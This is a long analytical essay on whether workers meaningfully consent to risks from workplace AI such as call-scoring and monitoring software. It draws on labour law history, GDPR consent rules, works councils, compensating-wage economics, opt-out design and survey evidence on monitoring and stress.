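Regulators allow workers more risk partly because workers have some choice about their jobs. This assumes that someone who takes or keeps a job agrees to its dangers. Valid consent must be informed, so the person knows what she is agreeing to, and free, so she can refuse without suffering for it. It must also be specific to the thing in question, and revocable, so she can change her mind later.

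### Three employees

Nadia applies for a job at the call centre, and the interviewer tells her about the scoring software and its effect on bonuses. Colin has worked there for ten years when the software arrives. Grace joins after the launch and agrees to the software, but a year later the vendor updates the program that scores tone.

Nadia comes closest to consenting, because she can turn the job down before she has given up anything for it. But suppose the interviewer tells her that 3% of agents wrongly lose a bonus each year, when the risk for someone with her strong Glaswegian accent is 20%. He has misled her, perhaps unintentionally, since the company won't know the higher figure unless it has tested the software on different accents.

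Colin heard about the software at a team meeting two weeks before the launch. Even if the director gave him every number she had, nobody asked him whether he consented. He came to work the next day, as he had for ten years. If that counts as consent, it is hard to say how he could have refused, short of resigning.

The question in Grace's case is whether her earlier agreement covers the update. Suppose the update cuts the number of agents who wrongly lose a bonus from 12 to 10, but the new version handles stammers badly. Grace has a stammer, and her risk rises from 1% to 15%. It would be unreasonable to ask 400 people to sign again every time the vendor fixes a spelling mistake, but this change might have led her to refuse. A sensible test for whether to ask again is whether the update could have changed her original answer. To apply it, someone has to measure the new version's errors.

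| Condition | Nadia (applicant) | Colin (ten years' service) | Grace (update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Partly: she knows about the software but not her own risk | Partly, two weeks before the launch | Only about the old version |
| Free | Yes, if she has other good offers | Hardly: refusing means leaving | Hardly: refusing means leaving |
| Specific | Yes, for the system the interviewer described | No | Only for the old version |
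| Revocable | Only by resigning | Only by resigning | Only by resigning |

The last condition is reasonable, even though contracts usually bind people, because the risk from an AI agent can change with every update. A borrower can't withdraw her consent to repaying a loan, but she knows what she owes. A worker exposed to an agent's changing risk is more like a volunteer in a medical trial, who can leave at any time without losing her ordinary care.

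### The case for treating employment as consent

No employment contract can list everything an employer will ask for over ten years. The economist Herbert Simon based his 1951 model of employment on this fact. In return for a wage, a worker agrees to follow the employer's orders within certain limits, and the employer decides later which orders to give. Colin's contract didn't mention his current headset, phone system or supervisor either, and nobody thinks the company wronged him by changing them. On this view, he agreed to let the company manage him, and scoring his calls is a way of managing.

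People also consent to much more dangerous things at work. *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (Hughes, 2018) reports that some ethicists, including Powell and Zwolinski, think informed consent is enough to make dangerous work ethical. Others think employers must also offer fair hazard pay or safety measures. If an adult can agree to work as a logger or a deep-sea fisherman, she can presumably agree to have her phone calls scored. She may even prefer it. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management* describes workers who liked automated management better than their previous human managers, and suggests that a clearly explained system can involve less guesswork.

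Individual consent is also unworkable for shared equipment. Suppose a warehouse needs all 400 workers to agree before it brings in robots, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one refuses is still 98%, and a single refusal would deprive the other workers of any benefit from the robots.

Much of this is convincing, and an employer doesn't wrong its workers every time it introduces a program they didn't specifically agree to. But in Simon's model the worker accepts orders only within limits. Nobody would read Colin's contract as allowing a supervisor to take away his bonus because of his accent, and having software do the scoring doesn't change that. Accepting management in general seems to include accepting a tool that does a supervisor's job about as fairly as the supervisor did, but it is much less clear that it includes accepting a new risk of 20%.

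### Anderson's objection

In *Values, Risks, and Market Norms* (1988), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that accepting hazardous work should not be treated as a judgement about what safety is worth. Economists had treated the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs as the price those workers put on their own safety, and had proposed using that price to set standards. They could defend this as respect for workers' choices.

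Anderson argued that taking a dangerous job can reflect a sense of duty. A father might work in a foundry because he feels he owes his children a steady income, which doesn't show that he considers the wage fair pay for the danger. Anderson also argued that people value safety differently in different roles. The father can only take or leave the foundry's offer as a job-seeker, but he can consistently demand safer foundries as a citizen discussing what conditions anyone should have to work in.

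One reply is that nearly everyone works because they need the money. If that need invalidates Colin's consent to the software, it also invalidates his consent to the hours and the salary, and hardly any employment contract would be valid.

But a narrower version of Anderson's point still holds. A choice shows a person's preference only among the options they were offered. By staying, Colin shows that he prefers the job with the software to leaving, but not whether he would prefer the software with a manager's review of low rankings or without it, because nobody offered him both. Even if his consent to the job is valid, the company can still owe him a reason for not spending £20,000 on the review.

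Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, later described employers as private governments that rule their workers without answering to them. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Free Market Fairness, Exploitation* gives the usual libertarian reply that companies have to compete for good staff and would lose them by treating them badly. How much this protects workers depends on how easily they can quit.

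A lack of protest is weak evidence of consent too. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people do repeated production tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers' motivation and sense of fairness didn't suffer. They reacted less emotionally to the AI's evaluation than to a person's. People whose rent depends on the result might well react more strongly than participants in an experiment. Still, if call-centre agents respond similarly, the director can't infer from a lack of complaints that the scores are right.

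### When courts presumed consent

American courts once made it a rule of law that employment is consent. Nicholas Farwell drove trains for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road. In October 1837 his engine ran off the track at a switch that another employee had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed his right hand. He sued the company for $10,000, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013).

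Massachusetts' highest court rejected his claim in 1842, in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw wrote that anyone who works for pay takes on the "natural and ordinary risks" of the job, including the carelessness of fellow employees, and that "in legal presumption" the pay already reflects those risks. Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had made as a machinist. In Shaw's view, he had taken the work voluntarily and fully knew its risks.

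Farwell's side objected that workers in different departments can't influence each other's conduct. An engineer, for example, can't supervise a switchman down the line. Shaw answered that courts would struggle to say where one department ended and another began. He added that the company's protection from liability came from the contract and did not depend on how well employees could look after themselves.

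But the contract had no express term about injuries. The court supplied one by presuming that Farwell had accepted the risk and that his wage had paid for it. Passengers had made no such bargain, and Shaw noted that the law held railways to the strictest responsibility for their safety. The company could therefore be liable to a passenger injured in a derailment but not to the driver injured in the same accident.

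The rule spread quickly. By 1851 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court could cite three English cases and New York decisions that supported it. In 1883, in *Yeaton v. Boston & Lowell Railroad*, the court called it "well settled and undisputed" that workers assume the ordinary risks of their jobs.

Shaw was more careful than the rule's later reputation suggests. He left open whether a railway would be liable for supplying a defective engine, and he stressed that nobody had accused this railway of providing a bad switch or an unsuitable switchman. Software that marks workers down for a regional accent is more like a defective engine than a careless colleague, so the agents might have had a case even in 1842.

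Shaw's argument from policy also favours the agents. He thought the law should place a risk on whoever can best guard against it. He believed this meant the workers, who could watch one another, report carelessness and leave if the company ignored them. An agent can't watch the scoring software at work or see why it gave her a 43. The vendor and the director can test it, so on Shaw's own principle they should bear the risk.

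The presumption became harder to defend as injuries mounted. In 1889 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that more than 2,000 railway workers had been killed and more than 20,000 injured in a single year. Injured workers who sued faced long cases and often got nothing. Employers faced occasional large awards, which worried them more as legislatures weakened the old defences. Both sides had reasons to accept a trade, and most American states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1920. Under these laws, the employer pays a set benefit for an injury at work regardless of who was at fault, and the worker generally gives up the right to sue for more.

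Workers' compensation made consent largely irrelevant. A roofer who knew how dangerous the roof was still collects benefits if he falls, and his employer has a financial reason to prevent the fall. But benefits usually replace only part of a lost wage, and they cover only injury and illness, so the 12 agents who wrongly lose a bonus would get nothing.

### Why European authorities distrust employees' consent

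European data-protection authorities start from nearly the opposite presumption. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data. IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* lists conditions much like the four above: consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Under GDPR's *Recital 43*, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, and it is presumed not to be free if a contract depends on it unnecessarily.

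Employment is the standard example of such an imbalance. The Article 29 Working Party, which represented Europe's data-protection authorities until 2018, concluded in its *WP29 opinion on data processing at work* that employees can seldom give, refuse or withdraw consent freely. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), kept this position in its 2020 guidelines. An employee who fears that refusing would hurt her career will probably agree to a monitoring system whatever she thinks of it, so her agreement is very weak evidence that she accepts it. Mondaq's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party WP29 GDPR guidelines on consent* explains that the same reasoning applies to job applicants, especially when the consent is a clause in the contract. Nadia's signature would therefore also be weak evidence of consent.

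The authorities make an exception when the employee loses nothing by refusing. In the EDPB's example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. The call centre could meet this test by making the software optional, with no penalty for agents who kept the old review.

Greece's authority applied the general rule to the accounting firm PwC. It held that employees cannot consent freely because of the clear imbalance between the parties, and it fined the firm €150,000, JD Supra reports. Employers could still process staff data on other grounds. Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent as a basis for processing* lists those the authority identified, including performing the employment contract, complying with a legal obligation and running the business effectively.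 The guidance also does not completely forbid employers to rely on consent, as Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* points out.

Because the authorities doubt that Colin can consent freely, the company has no reason to ask him, and he gets no chance to refuse. If the company did rely on valid consent, he could withdraw it and the processing would have to stop. Instead, the company has to show that it needs the data for a legitimate purpose, which probably protects him more than a form he would have been afraid not to sign. But a good reason to record his calls does little to establish how often the software may misjudge them. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that a system can comply with data-protection rules while setting unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

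### Consulting workers in three German firms

Collective voice, meaning influence through a union, works council or other representatives, could fix several of these faults. Representatives can hire an expert to test the software on regional accents, which no agent is likely to do alone. The company can easily replace one agent who objects, but not all 400. Representatives can also negotiate a written agreement with an end date and rules for which updates require new talks.

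In the 2025 OECD working paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez tested whether consultation can produce a better system. She ran a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system. Participants tried different features on a computer, then discussed them in groups to try to agree on one set, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of the paper. Milanez found that changing the system's design affected both productivity and job quality.

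Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. This suggests that the first design a company considers may be worse for its staff than it needs to be. In the call centre, correcting how the software treats accents would also help both sides, since the company gains nothing from ranking good agents badly.

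The result is based on the participants' own assessment of a simulation, so nobody knows whether the agreed design would have worked as well on a factory floor. Only three firms took part, all in a country where works councils have strong legal rights. Milanez calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The experiment concerned how a system should work, which is easier to agree on than whether to have it or who should get the savings.

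Larger surveys match her result. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which covered manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that workers had better outcomes where employers consulted them about AI. These surveys can't establish that consultation caused the better outcomes, because employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

### Works councils and union contracts

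German employees can elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, employers need the council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' performance or behaviour. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study of German employers, calls this requirement crucial in German labour rights. Call-scoring software would clearly qualify as such technology. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI has also been entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

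At one German telecoms company, the works council used its position to negotiate a general framework. Management agreed to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out plans for digital systems two years ahead. But legal rights don't guarantee this much influence. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examines how unequal knowledge shapes power over an algorithmic management system in Germany. Representatives who don't understand how a system works will struggle to negotiate over its errors.

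Unions can also negotiate protections through contracts. In July 2025, members of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA approved a video-game contract after a strike of nearly a year. The contract requires companies to tell performers how they intend to use a digital replica, an AI-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness, and to get their consent. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to the creation of new material. The union used its collective power to return a meaningful choice to each performer, and the resulting clause comes close to meeting all four conditions.

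### Minorities, non-union workplaces and late consultation

About 95% of those who voted approved the SAG-AFTRA contract. The other 5% are bound by it too, though it is hard to say they consented. The problem is worse in the call centre, where the software helps 360 agents and harms 40. If everyone voted in their own interest, 90% would approve the software, and the 40 would face the same 20% risk as they would without a vote.

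Representatives may also fail to notice the problem. Under German law, a workplace of 400 has a works council of nine members. If they were chosen at random, there would be a 38% chance that none of them had a strong regional accent. Elections aren't random, but a small minority can easily end up with no seat.

A collective agreement can guard against this by requiring error rates for each group, or by letting each agent choose human review, much as the SAG-AFTRA clause leaves the decision to each performer. Without such protections, a majority's approval is good evidence that the software suits the majority, but it can't justify the risk to the 40.

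Many workplaces have no worker representatives. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and German employees have a works council only if they elect one. AI may also make it harder to organise. TechEquity (2025) lists suppression of the right to organise among the harms that workers have experienced from new technologies. An employer can set up a staff forum, but it gives workers little bargaining power if management chooses its members and can ignore its advice. A non-union employer should not be held to a weaker standard because it has nobody to negotiate with. If anything, the absence of both individual and collective consent is a reason for an outside regulator to look more closely.

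The timing of consultation matters as much as who takes part. Suppose the call-centre company signs a three-year licence before it talks to the agents' representatives. The representatives ask for a version that handles regional accents properly, and the vendor says it doesn't sell one. Before the purchase, the company could have made this a condition of the contract or gone to another vendor. If it switches now, it will still have to pay for software it doesn't use, and the representatives can influence little more than the training and the wording of the announcement.

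Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and they want collective bargaining to cover both its introduction and its design. Freese (2026), in *Consultation Is Not Co-Determination*, contrasts feedback channels with the power to stop a rollout, attach conditions to it or negotiate who receives the gains. She is right that they differ, but early advice can still improve a system, as the German experiment suggests, even if the people giving it have no veto.

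Each update after launch reopens the question of consent. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, based on a German research project, concludes that some existing co-determination procedures need restructuring for AI, and proposes tools such as checklists, long-term plans and a moderated discussion of what a system should do. For Grace, the agreement would also need to require the vendor to test each new version on speakers with stammers, and to keep the old version running until her representatives had seen the results.

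## Can workers leave, refuse or opt out?

Colin, the call-centre agent with ten years' service, could try to avoid the scoring software by quitting, by refusing to be scored and hoping to keep his job, or by asking for a human alternative, such as the old review by a supervisor. If he keeps working under the software when he could do at least one of these without losing much, the director has some reason to think he accepts the risk, but very little reason if every option would mean a large loss.

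Many economists would also look at a worker's pay. If workers dislike a risk, employers may have to pay more to fill the job, and someone who accepts the extra money has less reason to complain about the risk.

### Extra pay for danger

Suppose two warehouses offer the same work, but one has robots that sometimes injure people. If both pay $18 an hour and applicants know about the injuries, everyone applies to the safer one. The dangerous warehouse has to raise its wage, say to $19, to attract enough workers. Economists call the extra dollar a compensating wage differential. It gives the warehouse a reason to make its robots safer, because the warehouse could then go back to paying $18.

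If the theory is right, a worker who stays is already being paid for the risk, and a regulator who intervenes forbids a bargain that both sides wanted. But the theory holds only if workers know about the risk and can easily move to another job.

Economists use these wage differences to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small risk reductions, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, quotes a newspaper's example in which lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. The value of a statistical life is then $1 million, the total extra pay 1,000 lumberjacks receive for one expected death. The blogger calls the story "entirely made up" and says there is no evidence that workers get such premiums.

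In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991), Viscusi argued that wage premiums for dangerous work were real and large. He estimated that American firms paid $3 million to $6 million in extra wages for each expected death at work. At that rate, a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death would pay $300 to $600 more a year. Viscusi also found that workers at four chemical plants judged their accident risk about right. In a sample of Oregon workers, smokers accepted about $26,000 in extra pay per expected injury, while non-smokers who wore seat belts required $83,000. This gap is consistent with people who care more about their health demanding more pay to risk it.

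### What the wage data show

Researchers can't observe the same warehouse worker with and without dangerous robots, so they usually compare different people in different jobs, and the results depend heavily on how they make the comparison. In *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, Dorman and Hagstrom (1998) used American survey data from 1982 and found that the estimated extra pay for dangerous work changed dramatically when they accounted for differences between industries and measured risk in other ways. Their strongest finding was that non-union workers probably faced both high risk and low wages, although theory predicts that riskier jobs pay more.

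One explanation, from *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a review of research on working conditions, is that more productive employers tend to pay more and also treat their staff better. Suppose a well-run warehouse is safe and pays $24 an hour, while a badly run one is dangerous and pays $19. Comparing the two would suggest that danger lowers pay by $5, even if the dangerous warehouse pays $1 more than it would if it were safe. Low pay in dangerous jobs therefore doesn't prove that workers get nothing extra for the risk. But the extra dollar is far from enough to make the two jobs equally good, and everyone at the dangerous warehouse would move to the safe one if it were hiring. The theory needs the jobs to be equally good for a worker's decision to stay to count as acceptance.

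Mas describes a study by Kurt Lavetti and Ian Schmutte that tried to separate these effects using Brazilian records of workers, employers and deaths at work. The table shows their estimates for an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, using a worker who earns $50,000 as an illustration.

| What the researchers held constant | Change in pay for the extra risk | Implied value of a statistical life |
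|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.8% | −$9 million |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | +2.8% | $14 million |
| These and the individual worker | +0.4% | $1.9 million |
| The worker, the employer and their particular pairing | +1.7% | $8.5 million |

Lavetti and Schmutte prefer the last estimate, which suggests that employers do pay something for danger once we stop comparing good employers with bad ones. But all four estimates come from the same records, and a researcher who expected a premium of a certain size could find a calculation that produced it. Mas thinks this has happened. He reports that the premium often turned negative when economists working for the US Environmental Protection Agency made small changes to the calculation. He also concludes that the published estimates look consistent largely because researchers and journals favour plausible ones. *Compensating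 Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) also describes persistent doubts about the credibility of these estimates.

Sudden changes in working conditions are a better test, because pay should fall when a job becomes safer or more pleasant. In an example Mas gives, daily earnings in small part-time jobs in German bars and restaurants fell by 2.5% after a smoking ban, which fits the theory well. The evidence from randomly chosen safety inspections in the United States is mixed. One study found 9% fewer injuries and no measurable change in payroll, while another found that hourly wages fell by 2–3%, perhaps only because the improvements cost the firms money.

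Some workers probably get extra pay for danger, but the evidence is much too weak for an employer to assume that a particular worker's wage already covers a particular risk.

### Employers' power over wages

The theory works best when employers compete for staff. An employer has power over wages, called monopsony power, when it can pay less or offer worse conditions without losing many workers. This can happen when few other employers are nearby or when finding and changing jobs takes time. According to *Do riskier jobs get correspondingly higher pay* (2021), workers who don't act as if they have comparable alternatives may be paid wages that reflect neither the danger of their work nor their productivity.

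This power doesn't always shrink the pay premium for danger. In American data for 2011 to 2021, full-time workers earned less and faced more danger where a few employers did most of the hiring, yet each extra unit of risk added more to their pay. Moving to a safer job would therefore have cost them more in wages. A high premium can mean that workers would have to give up a lot of pay for a safer job, as well as that employers pay properly for danger.

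Pay also adjusts slowly when the risk changes in a job that someone already has. Mas notes that any effect on wages is more likely to appear over the medium to long run than immediately. An employer that introduces a risky system may eventually have to offer recruits more, because an applicant like Nadia can still turn the job down. Colin already works there, and the company can keep him without a raise as long as quitting would leave him worse off than accepting the risk.

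The COVID-19 pandemic added a widely publicised, sometimes fatal risk to millions of existing jobs. In a survey of American voters published by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, only 29.5% of those who worked outside the home had received any hazard pay, including one-off bonuses. The share was 30.6% for union members and 29.3% for everyone else, but the sample included only 104 union members, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. If most of these workers got no extra pay for working through a pandemic, call-centre agents are unlikely to get a raise for errors they may not know about.

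### Nine years

A worker deciding whether to stay has to compare the risk with her exit cost, meaning what she would lose by leaving. Suppose a warehouse brings in robots that give a picker a 2% chance each year of an injury that costs her $50,000. That figure is plausible. Peter Dorman and Les Boden write in a 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute that injuries causing a week or more off work reduce earnings by about 20% over at least the next ten years. For someone who earns $25,000 a year, that comes to $50,000 over ten years.

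Her expected loss from staying is 2% of $50,000, or $1,000 a year. Leaving would cost her $9,000, mostly in wages lost while she looked for another job. Staying is therefore cheaper if she expects to work there for less than nine years, or less than about twelve if she discounts future losses by 5% a year. Over nine years, she has about a one in six chance of at least one such injury.

A worker could hate the robots at her workplace, think the company reckless and still be right to stay. Her decision shows only that leaving looks worse to her. If leaving cost her just $500, staying would be better evidence that she thinks the job is worth the risk, provided she knew about the risk.

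Because of the exit cost, the company could also raise her risk without making it worthwhile for her to leave. If she plans to retire in a year, the yearly risk could rise from 2% to nearly 18% before leaving became cheaper than staying, because 18% of $50,000 is $9,000. If she plans to stay for five more years, it could rise to nearly 3.6%. If every other warehouse nearby uses the same robots, leaving would cost her $9,000 without lowering her risk.

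Workers can change jobs more easily when employers are hiring. Suppose four months without pay make up about $8,300 of the $9,000. If employers hire less and her search takes eight months, leaving costs about $17,000, and staying is cheaper for the first 17 years. Unemployment can be low even when changing jobs is hard, because employers may be dismissing few people while also hiring few. Anyone who quits may then wait a long time for an offer. Studies of local labour markets tend to find smaller pay premiums for dangerous work where unemployment is high.

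Ann Rosenthal, a former safety lawyer at the US Department of Labor, says in an Economic Policy Institute announcement that workers who quit to protect themselves from a threat like COVID-19 lose both their pay and their eligibility for unemployment insurance.

Workers do leave, so they shouldn't all be treated as trapped. Viscusi attributed a third of all quits in American manufacturing to workers who learned about the risks on the job and decided that the pay didn't make up for them. According to Mas, 40% of moves between American employers are to a firm that pays less, which suggests that many people are willing to accept lower pay for better conditions. But Viscusi's workers left because they had learned about the danger, and harm from software can be harder to recognize than a colleague's chemical burns. A customer service agent whose accent the software misjudges may think that she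 is simply bad at courtesy.

### Refusing while keeping the job

Workers can sometimes refuse a tool without saying so. If a company requires staff to use an AI assistant, they can type in a few pointless questions and do their work as before. The researchers who studied the company with the 200-query target wondered whether some of its staff were doing this. Colin can't avoid the scoring software this way, because it scores his calls whether or not he cooperates.

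Workers who openly refuse can risk losing their jobs. In a New Jersey lawsuit, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her on 8 September 2026 after she objected to software that would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes. Tech Times' *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports that she had worked from home since 2018 and had good performance reviews. She feared the stress would trigger a lupus flare-up, and her doctor asked the company to take the pictures less often. According to the lawsuit, the company told her to accept the monitoring, come to the office every day or lose her job.

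If the allegations are accurate, her alternative to the software was impractical because the office was a six-hour round trip away. Commuting five days a week for 48 weeks would take 1,440 hours, the equivalent of 36 forty-hour work weeks. Mas cites an estimate that workers would give up 8% of their pay on average to work from home, and most of them have much shorter commutes.

Her claim rests on disability law, which can require an employer to adjust a job for someone with a medical condition. *Remote worker with anxiety wins discrimination case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar claim that succeeded in Britain over an ordinary camera. A tribunal in Croydon ruled that the company Holiday Extras discriminated against a remote employee with anxiety, ADHD and autism by refusing to let her switch off her camera. A colleague without a disability who disliked the camera just as much couldn't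 have made the same claim.

A few Americans have also opted out on religious grounds. In September 2026 the University of Kentucky exempted David Durman, an administrator, from using AI. Durman is a Humanist and believes that handing decisions to AI weakens his responsibility for his own choices. Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, explains that US employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs, including nontheistic ones, unless doing so would impose substantial costs on the business. The law doesn't cover personal preferences or political and economic views, so an agent who objects because the software gets her accent wrong has a weaker claim under this law than one who objects on religious grounds.

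The university could also grant the exemption easily, because it didn't require anyone to use AI. A software engineer, Erin Maus, had obtained a similar exemption from her employer in May. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, points out that neither case sets a legal precedent, since both employers agreed. Both exemptions cover only the employee's own use of AI, and don't stop the employer from using AI to assess that employee.

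### The right to refuse dangerous work

Many countries let workers refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure them. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protects such refusals.

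The rule protects workers who refuse a task only if they honestly and reasonably believe that it carries a real danger of death or serious injury. They must also have no reasonable alternative and no time to have an inspector deal with the problem, and where possible they must first have asked the employer to fix it. The employer may not punish the refusal, but the rule doesn't require it to pay for the hours not worked. British law similarly protects employees who reasonably believe they face serious and imminent danger that they can't avert.

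A picker could probably rely on these rules if a robot's brakes had failed that morning and her manager told her to work beside it anyway. But if the robots work normally and carry a 1-in-5,000 yearly risk of death, her risk over 250 shifts a year is about 1 in 1.25 million per shift. The danger isn't imminent on any particular day, although it could add up to more than she would accept. Most other harms from workplace AI are even less likely to meet the test. A lost bonus isn't a physical injury, and stress from constant monitoring usually builds up over months.

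There are good reasons to keep the right narrow. It lets one worker stop work before anybody has checked whether she is right, and it makes most sense for urgent harms. A company can repay a wrongly withheld bonus after an appeal, but it can't undo a fatal accident. Still, some slow harms can't be undone either, and a rule designed for emergencies does little for a worker whose health is gradually getting worse.

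American workers who refuse together may have more protection. Federal labour law covers many joint protests over working conditions, even when nobody is in danger. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists fired for walking out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore. But the law generally doesn't protect people who stay at work and refuse only one part of the job. Call-centre agents could walk out over the scoring software, but they would have less protection if they kept answering calls and blocked the recording.

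### When an opt-out is real

An employer can choose to let workers opt out. The call-centre director might let any agent choose the supervisor's five-call review instead of the software, with the same bonus available. The software would then be formally optional, but agents may worry that opting out will hurt their chances of promotion, or that the director will assume anyone who avoids the software expects a bad score. She could reduce the worry by keeping the list of who opted out from the managers who decide on promotions, and by publishing how the two groups fare.

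Colleagues can also unintentionally put workers who opt out at a disadvantage. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey cited by Osmonbekov, 37% of workers worried about falling behind their colleagues if they didn't use AI. Suppose the call centre adds an optional tool that suggests answers and cuts the average call from ten minutes to eight, so agents who use it handle 7.5 calls an hour instead of 6. The company pays a speed bonus to everyone who handles at least 95% of the average number of calls. As more agents use the tool, the average rises, and those without it can lose the bonus.

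While few agents use the tool, those without it still get the bonus. But once 85 of the 400 use it, the average rises to about 6.32 calls an hour, which puts the bonus threshold, 95% of the average, just over 6. Everyone without the tool then loses the bonus, although the company hasn't changed its rules or ordered anyone to use the tool. A fixed target of 5.7 calls an hour would let agents decline the tool and keep the bonus. It's reasonable to pay faster agents more, but the company could do that without taking the old bonus away from everyone else.

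The human alternative also has to be worth choosing. It is for the 40 agents with strong regional accents, whose yearly risk of wrongly losing a bonus is 5% if the supervisor reviews them and 20% if the software does. If they all switch to the supervisor, about 2 of them wrongly lose a bonus each year instead of 8. Another 4 of their colleagues still do, so the total falls from 12 to 6 because people who know their own risk can pick the review that suits them.

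Having a manager check every low ranking would do slightly better, cutting the total to 4 errors, so the director could argue for spending the money on that. But all 4 errors could still fall on agents with strong accents, who would then be better off with the supervisor. The director could also offer both.

Opting out works only if agents know their own risk. If 40 agents opted out at random, the expected number of wrongful losses would be about 13, slightly more than if nobody opted out. To make a useful choice, an agent with a strong accent needs to know the software's error rate for people who speak like her.

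## What harms does workplace AI cause, and who bears them?

Researchers know much more about some harms of workplace AI than about others. They have surveyed tens of thousands of workers about stress and counted injuries in warehouses with robots, but companies rarely publish how often their software wrongly costs someone a bonus. Most of the evidence is also about averages, which can improve while one group of workers becomes worse off.

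### Strain under monitoring

A computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%, according to Eurofound's analysis of the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. These employees report heavier demands than others. They are also more likely to experience job strain, meaning that the demands of their job exceed the resources, such as autonomy and support, that help them meet those demands. Of the three functions, monitoring has the most consistent link with poor health. Monitored employees in strained jobs report slightly more exhaustion and conflict between work and family than the strain alone would predict. Automated scheduling, if anything, slightly eased the effects of strain.

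These are correlations. A call centre with angry customers and high staff turnover may buy monitoring software because of those problems. Its agents would report more exhaustion than librarians, even if the software had no effect.

Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026), in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, tried to separate the effects of monitoring software from those of other working conditions. They used a 2022 survey of 27,242 European workers and held constant age, education, type of contract and five ordinary stressors, including time pressure and bullying. Workers under monitoring had 11% higher odds of reporting stress, depression or anxiety. If 28% of workers would report these problems without monitoring, about 30% would with it. One more ordinary stressor would raise the figure much more, to about 42%.

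The two-point difference could be too low. If the software makes people work faster, holding time pressure constant leaves part of its harm out of the estimate. The difference could also be too high, because the survey asked whether workers knew of any monitoring, and people who already feel ill and overworked may be more likely to notice it.

Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues found much larger differences among 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden (*Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, 2025). Severe psychological distress and accidents that led to sick leave were both about twice as common among workers highly exposed to algorithmic management as among those with little or no exposure. But only 84 people were in the high-exposure group, and the researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and Instagram advertisements.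 Workers who blamed the software for their health problems had more reason to respond than those who hardly noticed it, which may have exaggerated the differences.

Monitoring is older than AI. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. Monitoring correlated 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, so it accounted for about 1% of the differences between people in each. The effects seemed worse where monitoring came with performance targets. Some of the studies are experiments, which can show cause but can be very unlike a job. Siegel and colleagues describe one in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and they think laboratory studies probably understate the effects of monitoring in real workplaces.

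They also found no relationship between monitoring and performance (−0.01), which weakens the argument that better work justifies some extra stress. But the average covers very different systems. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was more transparent and less invasive, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

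Results also differ between countries. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) surveyed workers in all 27 EU states for the European Commission's research centre. Algorithmic management was generally associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress, but the size and even the direction of these links depended on what the software did. A related paper, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026), found the harmful links almost entirely in central and eastern Europe. It attributes this to stronger labour institutions protecting workers in the west. That is plausible, but differences in wealth and in the jobs people do could also explain the pattern.

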